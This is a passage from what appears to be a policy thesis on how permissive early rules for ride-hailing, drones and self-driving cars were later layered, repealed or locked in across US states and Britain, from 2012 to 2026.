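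Illinois passed a bargaining law in 2026. It requires companies to pay a fee on each trip to fund state supervision, according to *Three States Pass Laws Allowing Rideshare Drivers to Form Unions* (2026), by the consultancy Employment Practices Solutions. The Illinois and California laws both provide for arbitration, so an arbitrator may be able to impose a contract if negotiations fail. The consultancy puts the number of drivers in the three states at more than 500,000, while union leaders expect 800,000 in California alone. Drivers are hard to count reliably, partly because many work for both Uber and Lyft.

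### Why some states chose pay rules and others chose unions

*The Tip of the Spear* compares Washington, Massachusetts and California, and asks why three states run by Democrats, with similar levels of union membership, passed different kinds of law. Its answer is a sequence of four stages:

1. Unions and drivers' groups disagree about whether to seek employee status, pay rules or bargaining rights.
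2. A court ruling, legal settlement or ballot defeat discredits one of these options so badly that its supporters give up on it. The thesis calls this "foreclosure".
3. Unions turn to another option for which a "blueprint" exists, meaning a legally vetted design that someone has already drafted or tested elsewhere.
4. Unions and companies negotiate the details, and the companies win concessions.

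The 2018 ruling blocked bargaining in Washington before anyone had a design for it that would work at state level, so drivers there got pay rules. By the time Proposition 22 and the 2024 ruling had blocked employee status in California, the state could copy a bargaining design from Massachusetts, so its drivers got bargaining rights. Lawyers working on these later designs had learned from Seattle's failed ordinance which legal weakness they had to fix.

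The thesis uses process tracing, a method that reconstructs a sequence of decisions and checks each step against rival explanations. The evidence comes from court rulings, bills, transcripts, press reports and 15 interviews with people such as union members, legislators, lawyers and company representatives. The thesis examines when each group first wanted a policy and what it did to get it.

One rival explanation is that each state adopted whatever its strongest union wanted from the start. Washington counts against this, since the Teamsters had pushed for bargaining since 2015 and ended up with a law that left it out. Another explanation is that states adopted whatever the companies were willing to accept. This is harder to rule out because, under the thesis, a law needs the companies' consent to pass. Uber and Lyft may have become more willing to accept unions between 2022 and 2025. All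 three states also had influential unions, so the comparison cannot explain why many other states have done little for drivers.

Even so, the foreclosure account helps explain how layering happens. In Massachusetts and California, many unions first wanted to end contractor status, and after they lost that fight they turned to adding duties on top of it.

### Assaults, lawsuits and the federal liability amendment

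Assaults on passengers raised the separate question of when a company must pay for harm that a driver does. Uber received a report of sexual assault or misconduct about every eight minutes between 2017 and 2022, according to *Uber and Lyft Want Congress to Let Them Off the Hook* (Short, 2026). These reports range from unwanted comments to rape, and Uber provides billions of rides, so the figure does not show how common serious assaults are.

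Colorado added safety requirements to its 2014 ride-hailing law in 2026. Companies must investigate riders' complaints about drivers, including assault, harassment and stalking, within seven business days or face penalties. The requirements took effect in August (Kramar, 2026, *New Colorado rideshare safety provisions go into effect this month*). The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2025, after Uber threatened to leave the state.

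Juries have also held Uber responsible for assaults (Wilson, 2026, *Federal Measure Could Undermine State Rideshare Safety Laws*). A federal jury ordered the company to pay $8.5 million to a passenger in Arizona who said a driver had raped her. The jury did not find Uber itself negligent, but held it responsible because the driver had acted as its agent. Uber said it would appeal. In April 2026, another jury found Uber liable for an assault in North Carolina.

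A proposal in Congress would remove most liability of this kind. In May 2026 Vincent Fong, a California Republican, added it to the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill that also covers self-driving cars. His amendment would treat ride-hailing companies as operators of digital networks instead of common carriers, which, like bus companies, are responsible for their drivers' conduct. A ride-hailing company would be liable only if a court found that it had committed a crime or been grossly negligent. States could not define the companies as carriers. The Arizona passenger would probably have lost under this rule.

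Uber argues that people sue it after car crashes because it carries so much insurance, even when nobody alleges that the company was at fault, and that these lawsuits raise fares. This is a reasonable argument about ordinary crashes, but it does not explain why the amendment should also cover assaults.

The House transport committee adopted the amendment by 35 votes to 30 early in the morning, near the end of a 15-hour session, and then approved the whole bill by 62 to 2. The amendment was one of 160, and few people outside the industry were likely to notice it. But in June, nearly 1,900 survivors of sexual assault and more than 275 female state legislators asked House leaders to remove it.

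The amendment is still pending. The committee's chair said the bill would not reach the House floor until after the August recess (Ogozalek, *Graves*, 2026). Congress then extended the existing transport law to December 11, 2026 (APTA, *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension*, 2026). Democrats won the House in November, but Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the committee next, has said he will not start the bill from scratch (Wilson, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, 2026). It is unclear whether the liability limit will survive in a new version.

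### Layering in the United States and licence refusals in London

Uber and Lyft are still allowed to operate in all of these American cities and states, and their drivers are still mostly contractors. Washington, Massachusetts, California, Illinois and Colorado kept the early permission and added duties. New York City went further by limiting the number of cars. But the companies often received something in exchange, such as lower insurance requirements in California, so counting only the new duties overstates how strict the rules became.

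London's regulator came closer to shutting Uber out, without a new law. Uber entered the city in 2012 under existing rules for private-hire cars. Operators must satisfy Transport for London, the city's transport authority, that they are "fit and proper", and their licences expire after a set period. In September 2017 the authority refused to renew Uber's licence, citing the way the company reported serious crimes and checked its drivers. Hundreds of thousands of people signed a petition in Uber's support.

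Uber could keep operating while it appealed. A court gave it a 15-month licence in June 2018, after the company had changed its policies. In November 2019 the authority again refused Uber a new licence, because unauthorised drivers had used other drivers' accounts for at least 14,000 trips. A court restored the licence in 2020, and the authority granted a 30-month licence in 2022.

Uber kept its permission to operate in London too, but the licence's expiry date gave the regulator a strong way to enforce its demands. Uber had to show each time that it deserved a new licence, whereas in the United States opponents usually had to pass a new law or win a lawsuit. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were "workers", a category between employee and contractor with a right to the minimum wage and holiday pay. Uber gave its British drivers these rights the next month, though it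 counted only their time on trips, and it stayed in the country.

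## Drones: a hobby exemption repealed and a commercial ban relaxed

Unlike American ride-hailing rules, which came from dozens of states and cities, the country's drone rules come mostly from one agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls the national airspace. For years the FAA's rules for the same small drone depended on why a person flew it. A hobbyist had almost no federal rules to follow, while a wedding photographer needed the FAA's permission to take off. Since 2012 the rules have tightened for hobbyists and loosened for businesses, and the two sets are now much more alike.

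### How hobbyists won their exemption

People flew radio-controlled model planes for decades before anyone sold a camera drone, and the FAA mostly left these hobbyists alone. In 1981 it published voluntary safety guidelines for them, according to *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In 2007 the FAA announced that its mandatory regulations applied to commercial drones but kept the voluntary approach for hobbyists.

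Congress wrote that approach into law in February 2012. Section 336 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act barred the FAA from issuing "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". To qualify for the exemption, a person had to fly for recreation, keep the aircraft in sight, give way to crewed aircraft and follow the safety guidelines of a nationwide hobby organisation. The FAA could still punish someone who endangered other aircraft, but it could not set new conditions for hobbyists, however many drones people bought, unless Congress changed the law.

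Few voters were likely to notice the hobby exemption, since Ravich, in *FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012*, counts only six pages on drones in a law of 300. But members of the Academy of Model Aeronautics, the main American association for model flyers, sent Congress more than 90,000 letters in 2011, according to its magazine, Model Aviation (2012). The academy's *President Signs FAA Bill* (2012) calls the exemption the culmination of four years of work. The Senate's version would also have covered academic flying, but negotiators narrowed it to hobby use.

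Low public attention therefore helped the best organised group here too, in this case a club of enthusiasts rather than an industry. The legislators were probably thinking of the club's kind of flying, by experienced people in a field away from town. In January 2013 the Chinese company DJI began selling the Phantom, a drone that a beginner could fly on the day it arrived. The exemption also covered these new owners, many of whom had never heard of the Academy or its guidelines.

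The FAA first responded by interpreting section 336 narrowly. It published its interpretation in June 2014, after many questions about the section's scope (FAA, 2014). For example, pilots watching through video goggles did not qualify because they were not keeping the aircraft in sight. Hobby groups sued. Four years later, the D.C. Circuit (2018) noted in a separate case that the agency was still reviewing public comments on the interpretation.

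### Registration, Taylor's lawsuit and the repeal

Pilots reported 238 drone sightings to the FAA in 2014 and more than 650 in 2015 by August 9. In January 2015, an off-duty government employee crashed a Phantom drone on the White House lawn. That December, the FAA issued a rule requiring owners of drones weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds to register. Each hobbyist paid $5, gave a name and address, and marked every drone with an identification number. Owners who ignored the rule faced up to three years in prison. Almost 300,000 owners registered in the first 30 days.

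John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist in the Washington area, challenged the rule and argued the case himself. The FAA argued that an old statute already required all aircraft to be registered, so it was only ending its habit of not enforcing that statute against hobbyists. It also argued that the 2012 Act aimed to improve aviation safety. In May 2017 the court rejected both defences. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote that the FAA had never applied the old statute to model aircraft and had created a new system with new fees and penalties. The Act's general aim of safety could not override its specific ban on rules. "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler," he wrote, adding that Congress was free to change the law.

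Taylor lost on a second point. He had also challenged an FAA document that barred hobby flights around Washington, but he filed more than two months after the 60-day deadline. He said he had not known about the document until the FAA publicised it. The court ruled that this was no excuse, so the agency benefited from the early lack of publicity.

Congress restored the registration rule in December 2017 through the annual defence authorisation act, less than seven months after the ruling. By January 2018 the FAA had registered more than a million drones and owners, including 878,000 hobbyists, who could each use one number for several drones. Section 336 remained in force with a new exception for registration, so the change was a case of layering.

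Ten months later Congress went much further. In April 2018 the House had passed two conflicting amendments, according to *House Passes FAA Reauthorization Bill*, an analysis from the law firm Wiley. One, from Mark Sanford, would have kept the ban on rules for simple model aircraft but allowed registration requirements. The other, from Peter DeFazio, would have let the FAA apply general drone rules to hobbyists. The Academy of Model Aeronautics welcomed the bill in *House of Representatives Passes FAA Reauthorization Act* (2018) because section 336 was still in it.

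The final law, which President Trump signed that October, repealed section 336. The repeal took effect immediately, according to *Widesweeping UAS Provisions in New FAA Law* (Huber, 2018). Its replacement is *Exception for Limited Recreational Operations of Unmanned Aircraft* (U.S. Congress, 2018). Hobbyists still do not need a pilot's licence. But they must pass a safety test and register and mark their drones, according to a summary from NCSL, the association of state legislatures. They also need permission to fly in controlled airspace, such as near a busy airport, and must stay below 400 feet elsewhere. The law restored the FAA's power to write rules for hobbyists, in language close to DeFazio's amendment.

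### Whether near misses caused the repeal

Near misses with airliners are an obvious explanation for the repeal. Reports of drones rose quickly, and the FAA had collected more than 6,000 by April 2018. The D.C. Circuit described the registration rule as a response to the rise in incidents.

But the reports are weak evidence of danger. They come mostly from pilots who saw something for a second or two, and the FAA could not confirm that most of the objects were drones. In 2015 the Academy of Model Aeronautics examined 764 reports and found that only 27, or 3.5%, explicitly described a near miss. Researchers at Bard College used a broader definition, which included any object that came within 500 feet of an aircraft or that the pilot thought dangerously close, and classed 327 of 921 reports, about 36%, as close encounters. Even by that count, most reports described a drone that was somewhere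 it should not have been but was not about to hit anything.

The timing does not fit well either. Congress kept the exemption in *Public Law 114–190* (2016), an FAA law passed that July, although drone sightings had been rising for two years. The law even required drone makers to give buyers a safety statement explaining that they could fly under section 336. The first confirmed collision in the United States came in September 2017, when a hobbyist's drone hit an Army helicopter near Staten Island. The helicopter landed safely. The operator had lost sight of his drone, so section 336 did not protect the flight, and better enforcement of existing rules would have been as logical a response as repeal.

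By 2018 federal officials were talking mainly about security. McNabb (2018), in *FAA Pushes for Repeal of Section 336*, reported that Angela Stubblefield, an FAA security official, told a House discussion in July that section 336 was the "fundamental barrier" to registration and remote identification for all drones. Police who saw a suspicious drone could not tell who was flying it. The FAA wanted every drone to broadcast that information, but the section 336 exemption stopped it from requiring hobbyists to do so. In August, drones carrying explosives blew up near Venezuela's president during a speech, which made the security argument easier to believe.

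Part of the drone industry also wanted the exemption repealed. Unmanned Aerial's *FAA Reauthorization Amendment Seeks Section 336 Reform* describes the Commercial Drone Alliance, a trade group, as a strong proponent of repeal. Its members hoped to fly longer distances for customers and had good reason to want a common system for identifying drones first. The FAA, the security agencies and companies with money at stake now opposed the hobbyists, who in 2012 had been the only organised group interested in the issue.

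The near misses probably contributed indirectly. They led to registration, which led to Taylor's lawsuit, and his victory showed Congress how little the FAA could do. But no single incident caused the repeal. It passed as part of a large aviation bill, by 398 votes to 23 in the House and 93 to 6 in the Senate, and most voters had probably never heard of section 336. The repeal followed a slow change in the groups that cared about the subject, rather than coming soon after a shocking event as the backlash prediction would suggest.

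### Remote ID

The FAA used its restored power to write the Remote ID rule, published in January 2021. A drone in flight must broadcast its identification number, position, altitude and speed by radio, along with its operator's position. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can pick up the signal, but only the authorities can match the number to a name. Hobbyists with older drones can attach a small broadcasting module or fly at an FAA-approved site, usually a club's field. Drones of 0.55 pounds or less are exempt if flown only for fun.

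The FAA's first draft would also have required many drones to send their data over the internet. The agency dropped that requirement after more than 50,000 people and groups commented, many of them unhappy hobbyists. Tyler Brennan, who ran a drone racing shop, then argued in court that constant tracking was an unconstitutional search. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in July 2022, reasoning that people generally cannot expect privacy for flights in open airspace. Owners had to comply from September 2023, but the FAA did not enforce the rule until March 2024 because modules were hard to buy.

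Congress repealed the central promise of section 336, a ban on new rules for hobby drones. Hobbyists can still fly without a pilot's licence, but they have new duties. For someone flying a small drone in a park, the change means a free online test, a $5 registration and a drone with the required radio.

### From a commercial ban to Part 107

Commercial flights, by contrast, started out restricted. The FAA's *N 8900.313*, a notice to its inspectors, stated that they were prohibited without the agency's authorisation. The legal basis for this was uncertain. In 2013 the FAA proposed a $10,000 fine against Raphael Pirker, who had filmed a university campus for pay in 2011. A judge threw out the fine in March 2014, finding that the FAA had only a policy for drones and no binding rule. The National Transportation Safety Board reversed that decision in November, ruling that a drone counts as an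 aircraft. Pirker settled for $1,100 without admitting fault.

Section 333 of the 2012 Act already allowed exceptions to the ban by letting the government approve particular commercial flights before general rules were ready. The FAA granted the first exemptions to film and photography companies in September 2014. Each applicant had to describe its aircraft and safety procedures, and the pilot needed a licence to fly crewed planes. By the summer of 2016 the agency had individually approved more than 5,000 applications.

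The general rule, known as Part 107, took effect in August 2016. It replaced individual applications with one set of conditions for drones under 55 pounds. A pilot had to pass a written exam, keep the drone in sight, fly in daylight below 400 feet and avoid flying over strangers. Companies could ask the FAA to waive many of these conditions if they showed that a flight would be safe. Taylor challenged this rule too, and the D.C. Circuit denied his petition in July 2018. By then more than 100,000 people had passed the exam or otherwise qualified as drone pilots.

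The FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* describes the agency's work since 2012 as phased and incremental, and Part 107 fits that description. The agency granted thousands of waivers, mostly for flying at night, and in 2021 made night flights legal for any trained pilot whose drone had suitable lights. It also allowed some flights over people. From 2017 to 2020 it tested more ambitious operations with selected local governments and companies. Each step gave the agency records of actual flights before it relaxed the next condition.

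### The proposal for flights beyond the pilot's sight

Most delivery and inspection businesses need drones to travel farther than a pilot can see. They can already do this, but only with a waiver or a certificate much like an airline's. In the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, Congress told the FAA to write a general rule for these flights. The FAA published its proposal on August 7, 2025, almost a year after the September 2024 deadline.

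The proposed rule, Part 108, would move responsibility from the individual pilot to the company. Nobody would need a pilot's certificate, partly because one person may supervise many automated drones. A company would instead need an FAA permit, or a more demanding certificate for riskier work. It could use drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds.

| | Hobbyist today | Commercial pilot under Part 107 | Company under proposed Part 108 |
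|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification | Free online safety test | Written exam | Company permit or certificate |
| Distance | Within sight | Within sight unless the FAA waives this | Beyond sight |
| Maximum weight | 55 pounds in most cases | Under 55 pounds | 1,320 pounds |
| Usual height limit | 400 feet | 400 feet | 400 feet |

Pilots of small planes and helicopters object most strongly to the proposed right-of-way rule. Drones must now give way to all crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, an aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to yield to the drone in some circumstances (Ryan 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). This would not apply to aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, in the busiest controlled airspace, or over the most densely populated areas. Many small aircraft can legally fly at low altitude without broadcasting, so their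 pilots would have to avoid a small drone that they might not see in time.

Daleo (2026), in *The Great Drone Debate*, argues that the proposal's promise conflicts with such safety fears. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comments on this question alone. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

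The 2024 Act gives the FAA until December 7, 2026 to issue the final rule. White House officials have been reviewing it since July 10, and the FAA had not issued it as of December 3. Until it takes effect, companies depend on the older waivers and certificates.

The FAA has been even slower to restrict flights over sensitive places. In 2016 Congress ordered it to create a process for limiting drones near sites such as power plants. Ten years later the agency had only reached the proposal stage, according to *FAA Weighs Drone Restrictions Near Critical Infrastructure* (Ryan, 2026).

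The commercial drone rules do not fit any of the four outcomes for permissive early rules, because they began as a ban. The FAA relaxed the ban in stages and attached conditions at each one. Companies had an incentive to accept the conditions because they could not legally fly without the agency's approval. The FAA was in a weaker position with hobbyists, because their exemption was statutory and the agency needed a new law before it could require anything of them.

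### The privacy debate of 2013

The first wide political disputes over drones were about surveillance and war. In February 2013 Seattle's mayor ended a police drone programme after protests, before the police had used it in an investigation. The next month Senator Rand Paul spoke for almost 13 hours to demand that the Obama administration rule out drone strikes on Americans in the United States. Few people owned a drone at the time, so the argument was mainly about what government might do with them.

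State legislators responded within months. Thirteen states had passed 16 drone laws by the end of 2013. Florida required police to get a warrant for most drone surveillance, and Virginia barred most police use for two years. When Virginia's moratorium ended in 2015, the state replaced it with a warrant requirement. Texas went further and restricted private photography from drones. Journalists persuaded a federal judge to strike down that law in 2022, but an appeals court reversed the decision the next year.

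Privacy advocates had less success with the federal government. In 2012, more than 100 organisations and experts asked the FAA to write privacy rules for drones. The agency refused, saying their concerns did not involve an immediate safety problem. Cities could not easily fill the gap because federal law can override local drone rules. In 2017, a federal judge struck down rules in Newton, Massachusetts, that required drone owners to register locally and get landowners' consent for low flights.

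The privacy debate produced lasting laws in many states, mostly limits on the police, but it did not change section 336. It drew the attention of legislators who had no power over who could fly, while the officials who had that power did not consider privacy their responsibility.

### Gatwick and Britain's response

On the evening of December 19, 2018, staff at Gatwick, Britain's second-busiest airport, reported drones near the runway. New reports came in each time managers prepared to reopen the airport, and it stayed mostly closed until the morning of December 21. Airlines cancelled or diverted about 1,000 flights, affecting some 140,000 passengers, and the government sent in the army.

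Gatwick was a sudden and highly visible focusing event, but the police never found a drone or anyone responsible. They arrested a local couple, released them without charge, and later paid them £200,000 in compensation. Officers considered 109 of the 129 reported sightings credible because they came from people such as pilots and airport staff. Nobody has published a clear photograph of a drone there. The police closed the investigation in September 2019 still believing that drones had flown at the airport, though some drone enthusiasts doubt it.

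The British government had decided most of its response before the Gatwick closure. Earlier in 2018 it had banned drone flights within one kilometre of an airport and scheduled compulsory registration and an online test for November 2019. It had also consulted on new police powers. After the closure, ministers enlarged the airport zone to around five kilometres, with effect from March 2019. Registration began on schedule. The law allowing police to order a drone to land, and to search people for drones near airports, did not pass until April 2021.

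The Gatwick closure clearly sped up the larger restricted zone around airports, which ministers could impose without a new act of Parliament. It did less to speed up the police powers, which took more than two years. Britain continued to allow hobby flying but added duties, and probably would have done so without the closure, since registration was already law. A five-kilometre zone also does little to stop someone who intends to close an airport.

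### What investigators found in New Jersey

The largest American drone scare started in November 2024, when people in New Jersey reported large drones flying at night near sensitive sites. The FBI opened an investigation on November 20 and set up a tip line on December 3, partly because calls about drones were overwhelming emergency operators. The state's governor and one of its senators went out at night to look for the drones. Some local lawmakers demanded the right to shoot drones down and stricter rules on who could fly them, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2024).

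Officials gave their first detailed account of the sightings on December 14, in the White House's *Background Press Call on the Ongoing Response to Reported Drone Sightings* (2024). The tip line had received about 5,000 reports, and fewer than 100 merited further work. Investigators mapped the sightings and found that they matched the approach routes to the area's three big airports. Observation teams with radar found that every large fixed-wing "drone" was a crewed aircraft. Security staff had seen drones over two military sites, Picatinny Arsenal and Naval Weapons Station Earle, but nobody had identified the operators. Two days later the agencies said the sightings were a mixture of legal drones, planes, helicopters and stars.

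Some of the most frightening drone reports had ordinary explanations that officials kept to themselves. Reason's *Newly Released Documents Show What the Feds Knew* describes slides that the Transportation Security Administration prepared on December 17. Firefighters had warned off a medical helicopter because of what they took for three hovering drones. Flight records showed that these were planes lined up to land at a nearby airfield, and they seemed to hover because they were flying straight towards the observers. Another reported drone, said to be spraying grey mist, was a small propeller plane with condensation forming at its wing tips. On December 18, the FAA imposed new flight restrictions over parts of New Jersey and warned of deadly force.

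The next administration gave a different account. In January 2025 the White House press secretary said the FAA had authorised many of the drones "for research and various other reasons" (Phelps, *White House Addresses NJ Drone 'Mystery'*). She also mentioned hobbyists and said curiosity had made matters worse. Her account is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that many of the objects were not drones, and the White House published no flight records to support it. A year after the scare, The Washington Times (2025) found federal agencies still unwilling to answer questions. The December 2024 explanation is better supported because it rests on flight data that others can check. The sightings over the military sites remain unexplained.

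### Counter-drone powers

On the December 14 call, officials said the sightings showed why Congress should extend the government's powers to shoot down or jam drones, even though they had found no threat. The Biden administration had been asking for this for years. Shooting down or jamming a drone can break federal laws on destroying aircraft, intercepting communications and hacking. The 2018 Act that repealed section 336 exempted the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security from those laws when they protected certain sites. The exemption did not cover local police, though Huber wrote that the Act gave law enforcement almost unlimited freedom to react to drones.

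Congress did not act during the scare. In December 2024, AAAE (2024), an association of airport executives, predicted that a pending bill would probably fail for lack of time, and it did. A year later Congress included the SAFER SKIES Act in the annual defence authorisation act, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, according to Autonomy Global's *Breaking the Law Within the Law*. The SAFER SKIES Act lets state and local police and prison officers who have had federal training detect, take control of or destroy drones.

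The drone sightings in New Jersey probably helped the bill, since a congressman from the state who had pressed officials about them also wrote legislation to expand local powers. But there were other pressures to pass it, including the coming football World Cup in the United States and criminals' use of drones to smuggle drugs and phones into prisons. By June 20, 2026 the authorities had recorded more than 600 drones entering restricted airspace at American World Cup venues, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026).

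A joint rule issued in July 2026 sets strict conditions for local police who detect or disable drones. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes two levels of certification. Officers who only detect drones take an online course, while those who disable them attend a two-week course at an FBI centre in Alabama. They must judge that a threat is credible, respond in proportion and notify the FAA within five minutes of switching on equipment to disable a drone. Police may not use these powers solely to monitor or disrupt people exercising free speech rights, and contractors may not operate the equipment. By July 1 the centre had trained only 61 officers from 46 agencies, and an FBI official expects it to train about 150 a year.

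None of this changed who may fly a drone, and hobbyists kept their 2018 permission. During the scare, lawmakers had asked for stricter rules on flyers, but Congress instead gave the police more power over flights that were mostly illegal already. The local powers end on December 31, 2031 unless Congress renews them, according to *DA 26-656* (2026), an order from the Federal Communications Commission.

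## Self-driving cars in Arizona and Texas

No federal agency decides who may operate a self-driving car, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for drones. The federal government sets standards for how manufacturers build cars, while the states license drivers and write traffic laws. According to the American Bar Association, only five states and the District of Columbia had passed laws on testing self-driving cars by 2015. By about 2022, 40 states had laws of some kind. Some, such as Massachusetts, still required a licensed person in the car. Arizona and Texas let companies operate with few conditions.

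### Arizona's two executive orders

Governor Doug Ducey opened Arizona's roads to self-driving cars by executive order in August 2015, without a vote in the legislature. He told state agencies to support testing and encouraged universities to run pilot programmes. The main condition, according to the Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*, was that an authorised person with a US driving licence had to monitor the car. The transportation department, ADOT, could write more rules if needed, but its director saw little reason to. "We shouldn't be getting in the way," he said, when nobody knew how the equipment would perform. Hartley quotes the remark in *Policymakers tread the swirling waters of AI innovation* as typical of the state's approach. Collingridge saw this uncertainty as a reason to choose policies that are easy to correct.

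Arizona used the lack of rules to attract companies. In December 2016 Uber moved its test cars there from San Francisco, after California revoked their registrations because the company would not apply for a testing permit. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) called the state ideal partly because it required no special permits.

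On March 1, 2018, Ducey replaced his first order with one that let cars operate with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, Google's sister company, had just obtained a state permit to run a ride-hailing service, Smart Cities Dive reported. Under the new order, according to Digital Watch's *Arizona and California allow fully autonomous cars on public roads*, a driverless car had to obey traffic law and meet federal safety standards. If its system failed, it had to reach a "minimal risk condition", for example by pulling over and stopping. Police could ticket the company that operated it.

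The new order permitted more than the old one had, and most of its new conditions applied only to cars without a human driver. Test cars with a backup driver, including Uber's, were still subject to very little supervision. The local press nevertheless saw the order as a crackdown. A typical headline, from Voice Media Group, was *Arizona Will No Longer Be the Wild West for Testing Self-Driving Cars*.

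### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's self-driving system, was travelling at about 40 miles an hour with a backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel.

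The National Transportation Safety Board reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and it discarded the record of her earlier movement each time the label changed. It therefore failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

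The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, to avoid hard braking for false alarms. The company had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking whenever its software was driving. Avoiding the crash then depended on Vasquez, who had been looking down at her phone for much of the trip.

The board gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and lacking an adequate safety culture. It also found that Herzberg had contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and ADOT by not overseeing testing closely enough. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

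### What Arizona did after the crash

Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death. The company had already stopped its test cars everywhere, and in May it permanently closed its Arizona programme. Ducey did not suspend any other company or withdraw his order. Later that year, his chief of staff said the state had not been wrong to allow testing, even though it lacked answers to some safety questions. Arizona set up an institute to study them.

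The safety board also recommended that Arizona make companies apply before testing, with a plan for managing crash risks and inattentive drivers, and that a group of experts assess each application. In 2021 the legislature instead passed House Bill 2813, which put much of the 2018 order into state law, according to ADOT's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. A company that wants to run cars without drivers certifies that they meet the conditions and gives the state a plan for how police should deal with them, but no panel of experts reviews the cars first.

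The crash that killed Herzberg, which was sudden and caught on video, was about as clear a focusing event as this field has had. Three years later the permission was harder to remove than on the night of the crash, because it had moved from an executive order, which a governor can cancel alone, to a statute, which takes the legislature to repeal. This is strong evidence for lock-in, although the circumstances also helped the permission survive. Investigators found a great deal wrong with Uber in particular, and Uber left the state. Waymo had no comparable crash there, so Ducey could present the suspension as a response to one careless company.

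Waymo began selling rides in the suburb of Chandler in December 2018, and in 2020 it opened a driverless service to the public. Hartley counts more than a dozen companies testing over 600 vehicles in Arizona. In May 2025 Waymo announced a larger factory in nearby Mesa, and Governor Katie Hobbs, a Democrat who succeeded the Republican Ducey, praised the state as a home for new technology. Hartley also thinks that local governments and riders around Phoenix were more receptive than those in San Francisco. The last entry in ADOT's timeline of self-driving laws is from 2022 and covers small, slow vehicles that carry no people.

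Arizona regulates robotaxis under the rules it already had for ride-hailing. *Regulating Robotaxis*, a 2026 law review article, warns that states have little time to require more before current arrangements become hard to change. Robotaxis now run only in company fleets, and imposing duties on a few fleet owners is far easier than imposing them on millions of car owners. Waymo was providing over 400,000 rides a week across its cities when the article appeared, and by November 2026 *Fortune* reported more than half a million.

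### Texas bars its cities from making rules

Texas legislators passed their self-driving law, Senate Bill 2205, in 2017, in the same session in which they voided Austin's ride-hailing rules. Robert Nichols, who chaired the Senate's transport committee, told The Texas Tribune in 2023 that practically every car manufacturer had asked for legislation because they wanted to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in the state. Hancock's original bill, *S.B. No. 2205*, was about "research and testing". The version that passed covered every use of self-driving cars, including commercial service.

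Under the 2017 law, a car could drive itself with nobody inside if it met five conditions, which the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2017) sets out:

- It could obey state traffic law.
- It carried a device that recorded data.
- Its driving system complied with federal law and safety standards.
- Its owner had registered and titled it in Texas.
- It had the same insurance as any other car.

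Texas did not require a permit or any proof that the system worked. The law barred both cities and state agencies from regulating self-driving cars. California's legislature had given its motor vehicle department power to write and tighten rules, but in Texas only the legislature could change the rules in response to a problem. In 2021 it loosened the law further with a bill that, according to TxDOT's *Current Texas laws*, exempted vehicles designed to be driven only by an automated system from state equipment rules meant for human drivers.

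### Complaints in Austin

By September 2023 about 125 self-driving cars were operating in Austin, many of them from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The city's transport department received 33 complaints between July 8 and September 25. One witness saw two Cruise cars pull out in front of speeding police vehicles, which had to brake and swerve around them. Another report described a Cruise car that hit a brick wall. The car had no steering wheel, so emergency workers had to call a tow truck to move it. Other cars stopped and blocked streets until employees arrived.

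Cruise told the Tribune that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable setting. The 33 complaints the city recorded in eleven weeks are weak evidence for or against that claim, because the city counted only what residents chose to report. The state could not check the claim. Its transport department, TxDOT, said it had no duty to track incidents, and no agency the Tribune contacted could say whether anyone had ever fined an operator.

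Cruise stopped its driverless service in Austin in October 2023, when it halted the service nationwide after California suspended its permits. Texas did not require a permit for driverless cars at the time, so the state had none to suspend.

Austin's officials relied on persuasion. "We can't regulate," a city consultant told the Austin Monitor, but the city had written down what it expected of the companies. The city also publishes a dashboard of incidents, which includes only those reported to it by its own departments and residents. Houston told a local television station in June 2026 that it had nothing similar.

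### The 2025 law and its powers

In 2025 Nichols proposed a bill requiring companies to get state authorisation. Its main provisions became law that June as part of Senate Bill 2807. The law took effect on September 1, but the agencies still had to write rules, and companies did not need authorisation until May 28, 2026. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles opened a public complaint process at the same time, according to its *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

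| | Texas law of 2017 | Texas law of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State approval | None | Authorisation for commercial driving without a human driver |
| Proof of safety | None | The company's own written statement |
| If the system fails | No rule | The car must be able to come to a safe stop |
| Emergency services | No rule | The company must file a plan explaining how to contact it and move the car |
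| City rules | Barred | Barred |
| State power over a company | None specific to self-driving | TxDMV can restrict, suspend or revoke an authorisation |

TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* explains that an authorisation costs nothing and never expires. The department must approve an application if the paperwork is complete. Each day of operating without an authorisation is a separate criminal offence.

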